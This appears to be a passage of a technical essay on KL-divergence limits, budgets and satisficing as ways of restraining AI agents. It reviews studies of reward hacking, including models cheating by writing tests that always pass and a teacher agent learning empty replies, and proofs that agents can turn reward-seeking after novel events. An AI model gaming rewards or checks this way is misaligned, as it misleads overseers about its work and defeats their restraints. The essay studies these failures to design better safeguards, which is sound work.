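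The formula rules out deviation that doesn't raise reward. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points out that two answers with equal reward keep the relative odds they had under the base policy. An agent that restyled folder names for no gain would use up divergence that could have raised its score. But the formula can still make a rare action much more likely, because KL divergence is an average and, unlike a quantilizer's limit, does not cap the factor by which any one action's probability can grow. For example, one nat of divergence makes setting the file aside 36 times as likely.

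### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, set a fixed limit, in nats, on how far agents could diverge from a base policy, and recorded where they diverged. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a chat with a student. Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the teacher's base policy. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. The episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

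Cohen and colleagues first tried a fixed penalty per token, which they could not tune well, and then built a cap on total divergence into the agent's network. At each token, one output of the network set the fraction of the remaining nats to use. During training, they gradually raised the cap from zero to 10 or 20 nats per episode. They trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, then discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others. The 10-nat results therefore describe only agents that trained successfully, which are the relevant ones for studying what a capable optimizer does.

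The agents with a 20-nat limit learned to send empty replies. The student then tended to say nothing either, and the classifier gives an empty reply a neutral 0.5. These agents also switched from double to single spacing between turns, which fitted more rewards into the episode. The 10-nat limit was too small for the agents to change the spacing or guarantee an empty reply, but they still used almost all their nats to make empty replies more likely, with moderate success. They used a large share of the total on the first few replies.

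Once an agent has started sending empty replies, continuing adds little divergence, because the base model predicts each reply from the conversation so far. Suppose the base model gives an empty first reply a chance of 1 in 1,000, an empty second reply 1 in 5, a third 9 in 10, and each later one 99 in 100. The first three empty replies then add 6.9, 1.6 and 0.1 nats of divergence, and each later one adds 0.01. Twenty-three empty replies would add about 8.8 nats in total, whereas making each of 23 replies slightly more flattering, at half a nat each, would add 11.5.

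To see whether the teaching had become worse, Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, compare transcripts in pairs.

| Pair | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent v. base model | 11.3% v. 88.7% | 4.0% v. 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent v. base model | 15.3% v. 84.7% | 29.0% v. 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent v. 10-nat agent | 17.7% v. 82.3% | 14.3% v. 85.7% |

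The larger divergence limit produced the worse teacher. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a weak judge by present standards, but few people would dispute that a teacher who answers is better than one who doesn't.

Cohen and colleagues then retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total divergence limits. Although this halved the average allowance per token, the agents gave empty replies about as often as before with a limit of 10 nats and more often with 20. Switching to empty replies uses up divergence only once, and the agent benefits from the switch for longer in a longer conversation. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider total divergence rather than divergence per token.

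### When the spending comes early

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can produce a similar pattern. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that the divergence between models with and without safety training is largely in the first few tokens of an answer, where the trained model begins its refusal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that once an answer opens as a refusal, the base model already tends to continue it as one, so training has little to change in the later tokens. The same explanation would also fit the silent teacher.

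Under other kinds of training, the divergence appears in different parts of the output. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers models whose reward depends only on whether their final answer matches the majority of their attempts. A per-token KL penalty then favours changing the final answer rather than the reasoning before it. The model in *ShallowDefend* (2026) assesses a conversation before deciding how to respond, and the divergence between its trained and untrained versions peaks around the token that states the decision. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that its trained model's divergence from the base model stays high throughout answers to safety questions but low on general ones.

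These studies measure where training changed a model, not how an agent used up a fixed limit, so the comparison with the teacher is loose. They do suggest that divergence concentrates where each nat raises the reward most, which is early in the text when the first few words determine the rest.

Releasing the allowance gradually can prevent a large early divergence. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which reduces copyright risk by keeping a model's text close to that of a safe model, divides a KL total evenly over the steps, carries forward whatever is unused, and provably stays within the total. In the teacher example above, 20 nats over 256 tokens would be 0.08 nats per token, far too little for the first silent reply. But an agent that followed the base policy for about 90 tokens would accumulate the 6.9 nats it needed. Gradual release would therefore delay the switch without preventing it, unless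 the agent planned too few steps ahead to save its allowance.

### Why simple behaviour is cheap in new situations

A developer usually wants to keep an agent's behaviour close to that of people they trust, but has only a model that predicts those people. Suppose the IT staff never delete anything from the old server, and the model gives deletion a chance of 1 in 1,000. The model is a nearly perfect predictor, since the staff's behaviour diverges from it by only 0.001 nats. But an agent can make deletion certain while diverging from the model by 6.9 nats, and its divergence from the staff is then infinite.

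Cohen and colleagues' first theorem shows that even a very large amount of data may not solve this problem. The theorem concerns an idealized predictor, called Solomonoff induction, that weighs every computer program that could have produced the actions so far. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations start with more weight. The proof uses an event E that has never happened before, such as the first migration to a new kind of server.

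1. Take any program that predicts the trusted people. Alter it so that it makes the same predictions until E happens, and from then on predicts actions that earn nearly the highest possible reward.
2. The altered program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. The extra code has to describe E, the reward and the level of reward to aim for, and carry out the planning. The program's starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
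3. Both programs made identical predictions until E happened, so past data cannot favour either one.
4. The same is true of every program the predictor considers. Once E happens, at least a fraction 2^−Δ of its total weight is on reward-seeking behaviour.
5. The agent can therefore adopt that behaviour for at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats, however long it keeps it up.

If Δ were 30 bits, for example, the agent would need at most 21 nats of divergence. The theorem doesn't give a value for Δ, so it doesn't show that the 20 nats in the experiment would be enough for a dangerous plan. It does show that the divergence needed depends on how easy the plan and the event are to describe, not on whether the trusted people would ever act that way.

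More data helps only because more of the simple events have then already happened, so any event that has not yet happened takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this improvement grows more slowly than any unbounded computable function. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets. The theorem also allows an agent to imitate the base policy until something new happens, using none of its allowed divergence, and then use all of it.

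The silent teacher supports part of this argument. With 10 nats, an agent can always show a behaviour that the base model would show in only one of 22,026 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one human conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". The agents had therefore probably moved further from human behaviour than from the base model's imitation of it. However, the experiment did not test whether the strategies that earn the most reward are generally simple, and silence is simple regardless of how much reward it earns.

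### Limits on total variation

Total variation distance is a common alternative to KL divergence for measuring the distance between policies, but Cohen and colleagues show that it is worse. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. In the duplicate-file example, it is the change in the chance of setting the file aside, so a limit of 0.1 would let that chance rise from 1% to 11%.

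Their second theorem is that, under such a limit, only actions that are optimal for the proxy objective gain probability. If a suboptimal action had gained probability, the agent could shift some of that gain to an optimal action and raise its score without moving further from the base policy, so its policy could not have been the best one.

The danger is clearest when the base policy would never take the best-scoring action. If deleting a file outright earned the highest score, an agent with a total variation limit of 0.1 would delete one file in ten, even if its base policy behaved exactly like staff who never do so. With any finite KL limit instead, it would delete none.

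### How well KL limits restrain training

Developers use KL penalties mainly against reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting errors in how the score is calculated. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a small language model to please another model acting as judge and varied the penalty from 0.001 to 0.1. A stronger judge found similar reward hacking at every setting. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) used programming tasks where a model could cheat by writing its own test that always passed. Without any restraint, the model cheated in up to 49.8% of its answers. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the cheating but also most of the learning, leaving accuracy within three points of the untrained model's.

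*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows mathematically that a KL bound keeps reward hacking rare if the bound is small and the base policy rarely hacks, which helps explain why results differ. In the duplicate-file example, a behaviour with a 1% base rate can reach at most 8% under a limit of 0.1 nats, but 36% under a limit of 1 nat. A limit tight enough to exclude the hack may leave too little room for useful changes.

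Several groups have therefore tried to correct the score instead. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that a KL penalty helped a lot with an ordinary reward model, but was unnecessary once the reward model had been retrained to score unfamiliar answers cautiously. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards policies where the reward model tends to be more accurate, and reports better results than with a KL penalty across a range of tasks.

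Errors in the score can be hard to find before training starts. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case in which the base model gives a bad answer with probability ε and the reward model mistakenly scores bad answers γ higher than good ones. The reward model looks accurate on ordinary samples because bad answers are rare. Reweighting multiplies their odds by exp(γ/λ). If ε is 0.001 and γ/λ is 7, the share of bad answers rises from 0.1% to 52%.

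One proposed remedy is to have experts label a sample of answers that gives extra weight to rare ones, then use the labels to correct the reward model before training against it. If there are 100 bad answers, the accompanying theorem implies that 71,000 labels on typical answers would almost certainly miss some of them. About 1,500 labels on the weighted sample would find them all with 95% probability. On clinical notes and on a test of sycophancy, correcting the reward model with the weighted sample reduced reward hacking, but correcting it with a sample of the base model's own answers did not.

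### A base policy that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues prefer to change the base policy. Their pessimistic version gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the trusted people gives it. Suppose three plausible models put the chance of copying the file at 99%, 97% and 95%, and the chance of setting it aside at 1%, 3% and 5%. The pessimistic policy copies with probability 95%, sets aside with probability 1%, and asks for help the remaining 4% of the time. If any plausible model gives an action zero probability, the agent cannot take that action under any finite limit on divergence.

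The method makes it very likely that the plausible models include an accurate model of the people. If they do, the pessimistic policy never gives an action a higher probability than the people would, so an agent within 10 nats of that policy is also within 10 nats of the people.

Cohen and colleagues had no tractable version of the remedy to test, and they still described it as a theoretical alternative when they published the paper at a conference in 2025. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but are reluctant to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible. Plausible models can also disagree so much that every action gets a probability of zero, and then the agent has to refuse to act. The agent asks for help less often as it gains experience, but someone may always have to be available to answer.

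In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan fails as soon as people want an AI to do what they could not do themselves. Another replied that it is also hard to extend a reward to unfamiliar situations. The first reader thought rewards extend further than behaviour does, since people can reward an AI for curing malaria without knowing how to cure it. Cohen and colleagues accept part of the objection, as they expect their approach to allow performance somewhat above human level but not the best an AI could achieve.

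*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) handles new situations without a KL limit. Its agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but initially believes that a reward as low as −L is possible, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. A trusted mentor takes over whenever the total reward the agent expects, suitably averaged over time, falls to −1 or below. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, for a large enough L, the agent never brings about a given simple event until a mentor has done so. The agent also learns to do at least about as well as its best mentor almost all the time.

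This requires an L that doubles with each extra bit needed to describe the event. Like the pessimistic base policy, the agent is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run exactly. It avoids harmless novelty as well as harmful novelty, so it could not reach a result that was beyond all its mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might build a successor that lacks its restraint and that the mentor might be unable to stop.

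## What language-model agents do with budgets for tokens, steps and tool calls

Cohen and colleagues' agents could learn throughout training how best to use a KL limit. Most language-model agents get no such training with their budgets. A developer writes a limit into the prompt, or sets the surrounding software to end the run when the agent reaches it, and the model may never have worked under a budget before.

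A language-model agent can use up its budget for several reasons. Using more tokens, steps or tool calls may still be improving its results, which is the case the boundary theorem describes. The agent may also keep trying a task it can't solve, or it may have misjudged how much the task would take. Many agents stop before their budget runs out, and some of them would have done better if they had used all of it.

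### Stopping with most of the budget left

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave agents hard questions that require persistent web searching. The agents had one tool for searching and another for opening a page, each with its own limit. A run ended when the agent gave an answer or reached either limit. The table gives averages per question for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025.

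| Limit for each tool | Searches | Pages opened | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9 | 0.6 | 10.3% |
| 30 | 13.8 | 1.3 | 10.5% |
| 100 | 14.2 | 1.4 | 12.6% |

With a limit of 10 searches, the agent used most of them, so the limit probably cut some runs short. With a limit of 100, it used 14 and got seven questions in eight wrong, so it still had plenty to look for. Liu and colleagues found that the agent stopped because it believed it had a good enough answer or was stuck. It left most of its budget unused because it gave up early, not out of restraint.

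The remedy was a short note after each tool result that gave the number of calls used and remaining and told the agent to make the best use of them. On the same questions, the note raised accuracy by one to two percentage points for each of three models. It also let Gemini 2.5 Pro keep improving at larger budgets, where the agent without the note had levelled off. Because the note both informs the agent and urges it to use its calls, the experiment can't separate the two effects.

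A more elaborate version checks each answer and starts another attempt with the remaining budget, until one of the tools has no calls left. With a limit of 100 calls per tool, it answered 24.6% of the questions correctly. A variant that stopped at the first answer that passed its check reached 18.7%. Using up the budget therefore raised accuracy by about six percentage points, but the procedure required this rather than leaving it to the model.

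### Spending more when more is allowed

Tom Lamb and colleagues at Apple and the University of Oxford went further and trained agents to work within budgets. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, they used the open model Qwen3.5 in two sizes, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. Some agents ran errands in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps operated by writing short programs. Their budgets limited steps, tokens or API calls, which are single requests to an app. Other agents moved around BabyAI, a small grid world described in text, with a budget of turns. Each agent had one kind of budget, so the four kinds and two model sizes made eight settings.

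Each agent trained on six budget sizes in random order. It saw the total at the start and the remainder after every turn. To choose the sizes for AppWorld, Lamb and colleagues trained an agent on task success alone and recorded how much it used. The smallest budget was at the 1st percentile of that agent's use and the largest at the 90th. For the larger model, this gave step budgets from 10 to 29. The smallest budget would therefore have stopped almost every run of an agent that ignored it, and the largest would have stopped about one run in ten.

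The agent trained on success alone saw the same budget messages as the others, but its resource use rose with task difficulty and changed little with the budget. Agents whose reward depended on the budget generally used more steps and tokens when they had more available, most clearly on hard tasks. Their use of API calls rose sharply with difficulty but changed little with the budget.

Complementary slackness predicts roughly this pattern if the budget binds on hard tasks but not on easy ones. The extra spending also seems to have helped, since agents that spent more generally solved more tasks. When Lamb and colleagues tested the trained agents on unfamiliar personal-assistant tasks, success rose with the step budget at first and then levelled off.

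In one BabyAI run with a budget of seven turns, the agent planned a route that it expected to take at most five, and finished in four. It got no reward for saving the other three turns, but it also had no use for them, because it had already opened the doors it was sent to open. Success in these tasks is all or nothing, so an agent has nothing more to gain once it succeeds. The migration agent's score rises with every file it settles, so it can keep gaining until no files are left. Experiments with all-or-nothing tasks may therefore understate how much of an allowance an agent with an open-ended score would use.

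Three of the trained agents that Lamb and colleagues examined also learned to fit more API calls into each step. They made about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of 10 steps, compared with about 1.5 or 1.6 with a budget of 32. The agent trained on success alone made about one call per step whatever its budget. The prompt for every agent included advice to combine calls, since a step counted the same however many calls it contained.

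Combining calls is sensible, but it shifts activity into a quantity that the budget doesn't limit. In BabyAI, an agent that sends seven moves at once makes all of them before it sees the result of the first. The same could happen in the migration if the manager counted commands instead of changes, because an agent short of commands would have a reason to write a single command that renames a thousand files.

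### Ten ways to reward an agent with a budget

Lamb and colleagues compared ten rewards that depend on the budget with the reward for success alone. Let R be 1 if the agent solves the task and 0 if it doesn't, and let c be the amount it used divided by its budget, so c is above 1 when it goes over budget. Seven of the ten are the most relevant to whether agents leave some of their allowance unused.

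- Gate pays R if c ≤ 1 and nothing otherwise.
- Gate-Neg pays R if c ≤ 1 and −1 otherwise.
- Linear-Cost pays R − c/2, with the deduction limited to 1, so it charges from the first unit.
- Sigmoid pays R − 1/(1 + exp(−2(c − 1))), a deduction that also applies from the start but rises fastest near the limit.
- Sigmoid-Gate leaves the reward alone up to the limit and then lowers it gradually.
- Linear-Mag also starts at the limit, and deducts half a point for an overrun as large as the budget itself.
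- Dual adds a surcharge to Linear-Mag's deduction for going over at all. The surcharge can reach half a point, and training raises it for any budget that the agent exceeds in more than 5% of runs.

The table applies them to an agent with 20 steps. The last column gives each reward's mean regret. At each budget, Lamb and colleagues subtracted the share of tasks that an agent solved from the share that the best of the ten methods solved, then averaged these gaps over all budgets and the eight settings. A method that was always the best would have a regret of zero.

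| Reward | Solved in 10 steps | Solved in 20 | Failed after 20 | Solved in 30 | Mean regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 2.92 |
| Gate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | 3.82 |
| Sigmoid | 0.73 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.27 | 4.31 |
| Gate-Neg | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Linear-Mag | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 14.01 |

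Gate doesn't reward agents for unspent budget, yet its agents solved slightly more tasks within budget than those trained with Linear-Cost or Sigmoid, which penalize spending from the first step. The differences are too small to rank the three, because Lamb and colleagues trained most agents only once, and the Linear-Mag agent's results at mid-sized budgets varied by about ten points across three training runs. It is safer to conclude only that penalizing spending from the first step brought no visible gain in tasks solved. Regret doesn't measure how much budget was left at the end, so it can't show whether savings are worth rewarding.

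A penalty that starts with the first unit used can also discourage an agent from trying. Suppose a task would take all 20 steps and the agent has a 40% chance of solving it. Under Linear-Cost, trying earns 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 on average, while giving up after two steps loses only 0.05, so the agent does better by giving up. Under Gate, trying earns 0.4 on average and giving up earns nothing.

Gate-Neg agents generally kept to their budgets most reliably but solved fewer tasks. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the heavy penalty makes an agent hesitate near the limit. If an agent has a 30% chance of finishing in time and will otherwise go over, continuing earns 0.3 on average under Gate but 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 under Gate-Neg, so the Gate-Neg agent should stop and accept a failure. Such an agent will leave budget unused on hard tasks, for the same reason that a heavy fine makes a maximizer keep a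 safety margin.

Linear-Mag probably did so badly because it is too lenient. An agent that takes 30 steps instead of 20 keeps three quarters of its reward, so it can gain by overspending whenever that makes success more likely. It has the same incentive as the executor that could still gain after a fine of 3.

Whether the agents could exceed the limit during training also mattered. An eighth method, called Trunc, stopped every training run at the limit and rewarded any success achieved by then. It gives the same rewards as Gate, but its regret was 7.56. Agents trained with Gate could exceed the limit, receive no reward, and learn from that. This is harmless in a simulation, but an agent that learned to respect a deviation allowance by exceeding it on a real server would do damage while learning, so it would need to train on a copy of the system.

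None of the agents stayed within budget every time, and Lamb and colleagues recommend enforcing strict budgets with a cutoff. Their agents were small models from one family, so larger ones may need less training to reach the same point.

### Running out on an unsolved task

A cutoff keeps an agent within its budget but also ends runs that might have succeeded. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Iftesam Nabi and colleagues at Louisiana Tech University measured this loss and tested whether telling the agent about the limit reduced it. Their agent repaired short, faulty Python programs. On each turn it submitted a complete program and received the number of hidden tests the program had passed. The study comprised 5,835 runs. Its main experiment used 136 programs, each repaired four times under five conditions, with a limit of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts.

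| What the agent was told | Limit enforced | Programs repaired | Average tokens per run | Runs stopped by the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 73.5% | 10,088 | none |
| The limit | No | 76.5% | 9,281 | none |
| Nothing | Yes | 53.5% | 630 | 253 of 544 |
| An unrelated sentence | Yes | 60.7% | 602 | 214 of 544 |
| The limit | Yes | 57.9% | 609 | 229 of 544 |

Enforcing the limit without telling the agent about it cut the share of programs repaired by 20 percentage points. It also cut the tokens used per successful repair from 13,720 to 1,179, so most of the tokens it saved had led to few repairs.

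Telling the agent about the limit did not help. Nabi and colleagues compared the announcement with a placebo, a sentence of similar length saying that the task was one of a batch of automated evaluations. The agent did 4.4 points better with the announcement than with no message, and 7.2 points better with the placebo. The announcement thus did 2.8 points worse than the placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.2 points worse to 0.7 better. With a limit of one attempt, it did 4.2 points worse. A running countdown of the tokens left made no difference either.

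Nabi and colleagues think that any added sentence may shift the model's behaviour, though they tried only one placebo and can't rule out that its mention of evaluations mattered. Their result also weakens the evidence for Liu and colleagues' note, which raised accuracy by only a point or two on the hardest questions, because Liu and colleagues did not compare it with an unrelated message. Both results may still be right, since the web searchers tended to stop too early, which a reminder of their remaining budget could correct, while the repair agent tended to stop too late.

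When Nabi and colleagues stated a token limit but did not enforce it, the agent used on average six times as many tokens as the limit allowed. Most of the tokens came from 121 of the 544 runs, which continued until they reached a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens. The agent had no proper way to give up, because apart from some technical limits, a run ended only when the program passed its tests. Until then, the software kept prompting it for another attempt. An agent that could not find the fault would therefore keep using tokens whatever budget the prompt stated, so the high average may not reflect disregard for the budget.

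A weaker model, with 4 billion parameters, repaired 11% of the programs it tried when it had no token limit. With a limit, it repaired none and ran out of tokens in all 108 runs, so using up the budget does not show that it found a good use for every token.

Even the runs that the limit stopped did not use exactly 1,532 tokens, because the software started another attempt only if there was room for the conversation so far and 512 tokens for the reply. As with the indivisible shortcuts in the migration, an agent can have to stop with part of its budget unused.

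Nabi and colleagues tested open models, compressed to run on ordinary processors, on short tasks. A stronger model with a larger task might plan around a limit it is given. But Lamb and colleagues got broadly similar results with small models. Their untrained agents were also shown the budget at every turn and handled it badly. The 9-billion-parameter version stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs, and it improved only after training that penalized overspending.

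### An agent with a way to hand the task back

An agent that has made no progress could stop and return the task. In *Vibe Building*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) built this into PE-Loop, an agent that designs the structural frames of buildings. A design has to satisfy earthquake and wind rules, and the agent may run a physics simulator up to 15 times to check.

PE-Loop follows a fixed routine that starts by testing the thickest columns allowed. If that design passes, it looks for the thinnest columns that also pass, halving the range each time, which takes at most nine simulator runs in all. If even the thickest columns fail, a language model chooses one larger change, such as adding a wall, and the search begins again. After three such changes, or once the budget is used up, PE-Loop reports that it could not find a design.

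One agent used up its budget of simulator runs in 0% to 6.4% of answers, depending on which of four language models it used. Four general-purpose agents, including Codex and Claude Code, had the same simulator and budget. When they ran on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they used up the budget in 58% to 92% of answers.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the option of escalating. The experiment doesn't isolate that option, because PE-Loop also has a search that ends by itself after a few tests, and its software decides when to escalate. A language model free to make that decision might not escalate, or might escalate too soon. A low rate of budget exhaustion is also not always a good sign. On another model, Kimi K3, one of the rival agents used up its budget in only 2.5% of answers but ran out of time in 93%.

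Jiang and colleagues also ran a search with no language model on a set of easier buildings. It found acceptable designs in 98.3% of cases, the same rate as PE-Loop, but used at least 97.8% of its budget, while PE-Loop used 56%. PE-Loop's designs needed 5.7% more concrete, but 72% of them passed a wind check used only after the designs were finished, compared with 19% to 31% for the search without a language model.

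### Misjudging how much is left to do

An agent can give up at the right moment only if it can detect that it is failing. Lin and colleagues tested this in *BAGEN* with five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on four kinds of task: solving a box-pushing puzzle, doing web research, repairing real software, and running a simulated warehouse for 24 weeks. They first recorded complete runs with no budget. Then they showed each model its own run up to a certain turn, with a summary of what it had used so far, and asked it to predict a range for how much more it would use or label the task impossible.

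In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated how much more of the budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They mostly switched to predicting failure in the last fifth of the budget.

The summary already included the counts, so these are errors of prediction. An agent that has to keep its own count could also miscount. Being good at the task did not guarantee good predictions. In web research, Claude Opus 4.7 solved more tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (75.8% versus 71.1%), but its predicted ranges contained the true cost less often (23.1% versus 36.5%).

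The predictions were still useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run the first time the model called it impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The lower success rate may be acceptable when failed runs are expensive.

Training improved some predictions more than others. Lin and colleagues trained a small model on the box-pushing puzzle, and its accuracy in judging whether it would succeed rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Its predicted ranges for resource use contained the true figure 10.5% of the time before training, and only 47% of the time after more extensive training. The model's training on one kind of task carried over poorly to others.

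The warehouse task is the closest of the four to a deviation allowance, because the agent uses up money, time and storage space in the simulated business. Lin and colleagues compared the models' predictions with a simple projection that assumed average use would stay the same for the rest of the run. The models usually predicted storage space better than the projection did, especially early on, but the projection was often about as good for money.

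A manager could use the same projection as a check. If the migration agent has used 60 of its 100 points on the first 10,000 of 40,000 files, it is on course to use 240. An agent that expects the rest to go smoothly will not ask for help until it has no points left and the company's files are split between two servers. The manager could avoid this by requiring a report as soon as the projected total passes the allowance.

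### Telling the causes apart

Trying several budget sizes on similar tasks can help to show why an agent ran out, because the causes respond differently.

| Why the agent runs out | What usually happens with a larger budget | What the manager can do |
|---|---|---|
| Further spending improves the result | It spends more and achieves more | Decide what the improvement is worth |
| It can't solve the task | It spends more and achieves little | Let it hand the task back |
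| It misjudges what the task will take | It may finish, or run out at a later stage | Supply a running total and a projection |

On a smaller set of programs, Nabi and colleagues' main model repaired 63% when it had enough tokens for one attempt, 71% with enough for two and 82% with enough for four. So some of the runs that ended at the tighter limits would have succeeded with more tokens. The 4-billion-parameter model gained nothing from a limit of any size. Both models could run out of budget equally often, but a larger budget would make sense only for the stronger one.

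All five of these studies limited resources, and none varied how many unrequested changes an agent was allowed to make. In AppWorld, Lamb and colleagues told every agent to "Do exactly what the task asks for, nothing more", whatever its budget, so their results cannot show whether an agent allowed ten unrequested changes would make all ten. Researchers could test this in the same simulated apps by allowing none, five or twenty such changes, offering some that shorten the task and some that don't, and counting how many of each kind the agents make.

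Being stuck could be the most harmful of the three causes in that setting. When the repair agent failed, it used tokens on another attempt and left everything else as it was. A migration agent that can't copy a folder because the payroll program is using it could make more intrusive changes. It might use 5 points to change who can open the folder, then 20 to reconfigure the payroll program, and then 20 more to pause another program that it suspects of interfering. If none of this works, the agent has used 45 points, the folder is still on the old server, and somebody has to reverse three changes before payday.

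## Satisficing: does an agent with a modest target leave allowance unspent?

The manager could ask the migration agent for at least 39,900 files instead of as many as possible. A satisficer, an agent that accepts any option reaching a set target, would then need no further shortcuts, but it might still take them. The careful way of doing the migration settles 39,900 files and uses 35 points, while the hasty way settles 39,940 and uses 95. Both reach the target, so how much of the allowance goes unused depends on how the agent chooses between them.

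### Satisficing as a stopping rule

The idea comes from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who doubted that people have the knowledge or computing skill to compare every option and pick the best. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) gives the example of a house seller who considers $15,000 an acceptable price. If offers arrive one at a time and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next, the seller can take the first offer of $15,000 or more. Simon called this threshold an aspiration level, and in 1956 he named the behaviour satisficing.

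This is a rule for when to stop searching. The seller would still rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but doesn't wait to find out whether anyone will pay it. Later writers on AI often use the word for an agent whose utility rises up to a threshold and is flat above it. To such a seller, $25,000 is worth no more than $16,000. Such an agent is still a maximizer, and under uncertainty it will look for the option that minimizes its expected shortfall.

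Programmers seem to write stopping rules without being told to. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) describes a 2009 study by Rosenfeld and Kraus of 98 programs that computer science students wrote for two optimization problems. The students were graded on performance and could use as much computing power as they liked, yet none of the programs computed the exact optimum. Independent judges found that about three quarters of the programs dealt with the most urgent goals first, stopped at a good enough result, and lowered their targets when they had to.

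### A target of 120

In the worked example, an executor that deviates by x scores V(x) = 100 + 12x − x², and x may be at most 4. If its target is 120, any deviation from 2 to 4 is acceptable, because the score rises from 120 at x = 2 to 132 at x = 4.

| How the executor chooses | Deviation used | Left unused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First acceptable plan, searching up from zero | 2 | 2 | 120 |
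| First acceptable plan, searching down from the cap | 4 | 0 | 132 |
| At random | 3 on average | 1 on average | 126.7 on average |
| Least deviation | 2 | 2 | 120 |
| Highest score | 4 | 0 | 132 |

An agent that follows Simon's rule accepts the first option that meets its target, so it can use very little of its allowance or nearly all of it, depending on where its search begins. It will stop early if it starts from the approved plan and adds shortcuts one by one, but if it starts from the fastest method it knows, it will accept that method and look no further.

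A satisficer can deviate more than a maximizer. With a cap of 9, a maximizer stops at 6, because going further would lower its score. A satisficer with a target of 120 can accept any deviation from 2 to 9, because the score doesn't fall back to 120 until x = 10. If it chooses uniformly at random from that range, it goes past 6 with probability 3/7.

A higher target requires more deviation. To reach a score of T, the executor must deviate by at least 6 − √(136 − T). Raising the target from 120 to 127 raises this minimum from 2 to 3, and a target of 132 requires the whole allowance. Simon expected aspiration levels to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. An executor that raises its target after an easy start will therefore use more of its allowance.

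If the target is above 132, no permitted plan can reach it. An agent that follows a learning rule called Risk-sensitive Satisficing may then keep switching between actions. The rule values each action by its share of past trials multiplied by its average surplus or shortfall against the target. Suppose the target is 0.8, and the agent has tried action A six times and action B four times. If A has averaged 0.9, its value is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and each further trial raises its share and makes the agent more likely to repeat it. According to *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025), the agent stops exploring as soon as it finds an action that exceeds the target. But if both actions have averaged 0.7, A's value is −0.06 and B's is −0.04, so the agent chooses whichever it has tried less. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) confirms that exploration does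 not settle when the target is too high, and examines adjusting the target based on what the agent observes. On a real server, each new attempt could use more of the allowance.

### Why wanting to be sure uses up the allowance

Suppose the executor can't predict its score exactly, and the actual score is V(x) plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. With 2 units of deviation, the executor has a 50% chance of reaching 120. With 3 units the chance is 92%, and with 4 it is 99.2%. If the manager tells the executor to make success as likely as possible, it will use all 4 units.

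Maximizing the chance of reaching a target is the same as maximizing a utility that is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A modest target doesn't change how hard the executor tries, because the executor can nearly always do something more to be surer of success. After settling its 39,900 files, a migration agent with this objective might use another 20 points to pause the payroll program and check its copies again.

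The manager can avoid this by setting a target for the probability too. An executor that needs only a 95% chance of reaching 120 can plan for a deviation of 3.21 and leave 0.79 unused. For a 99% chance it needs 3.91, and it cannot achieve 99.9% under the cap. Demanding near certainty therefore has much the same effect as demanding the maximum. Uncertainty about deviation, by contrast, made an executor hold back some of its allowance.

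### Whether satisficers become maximizers

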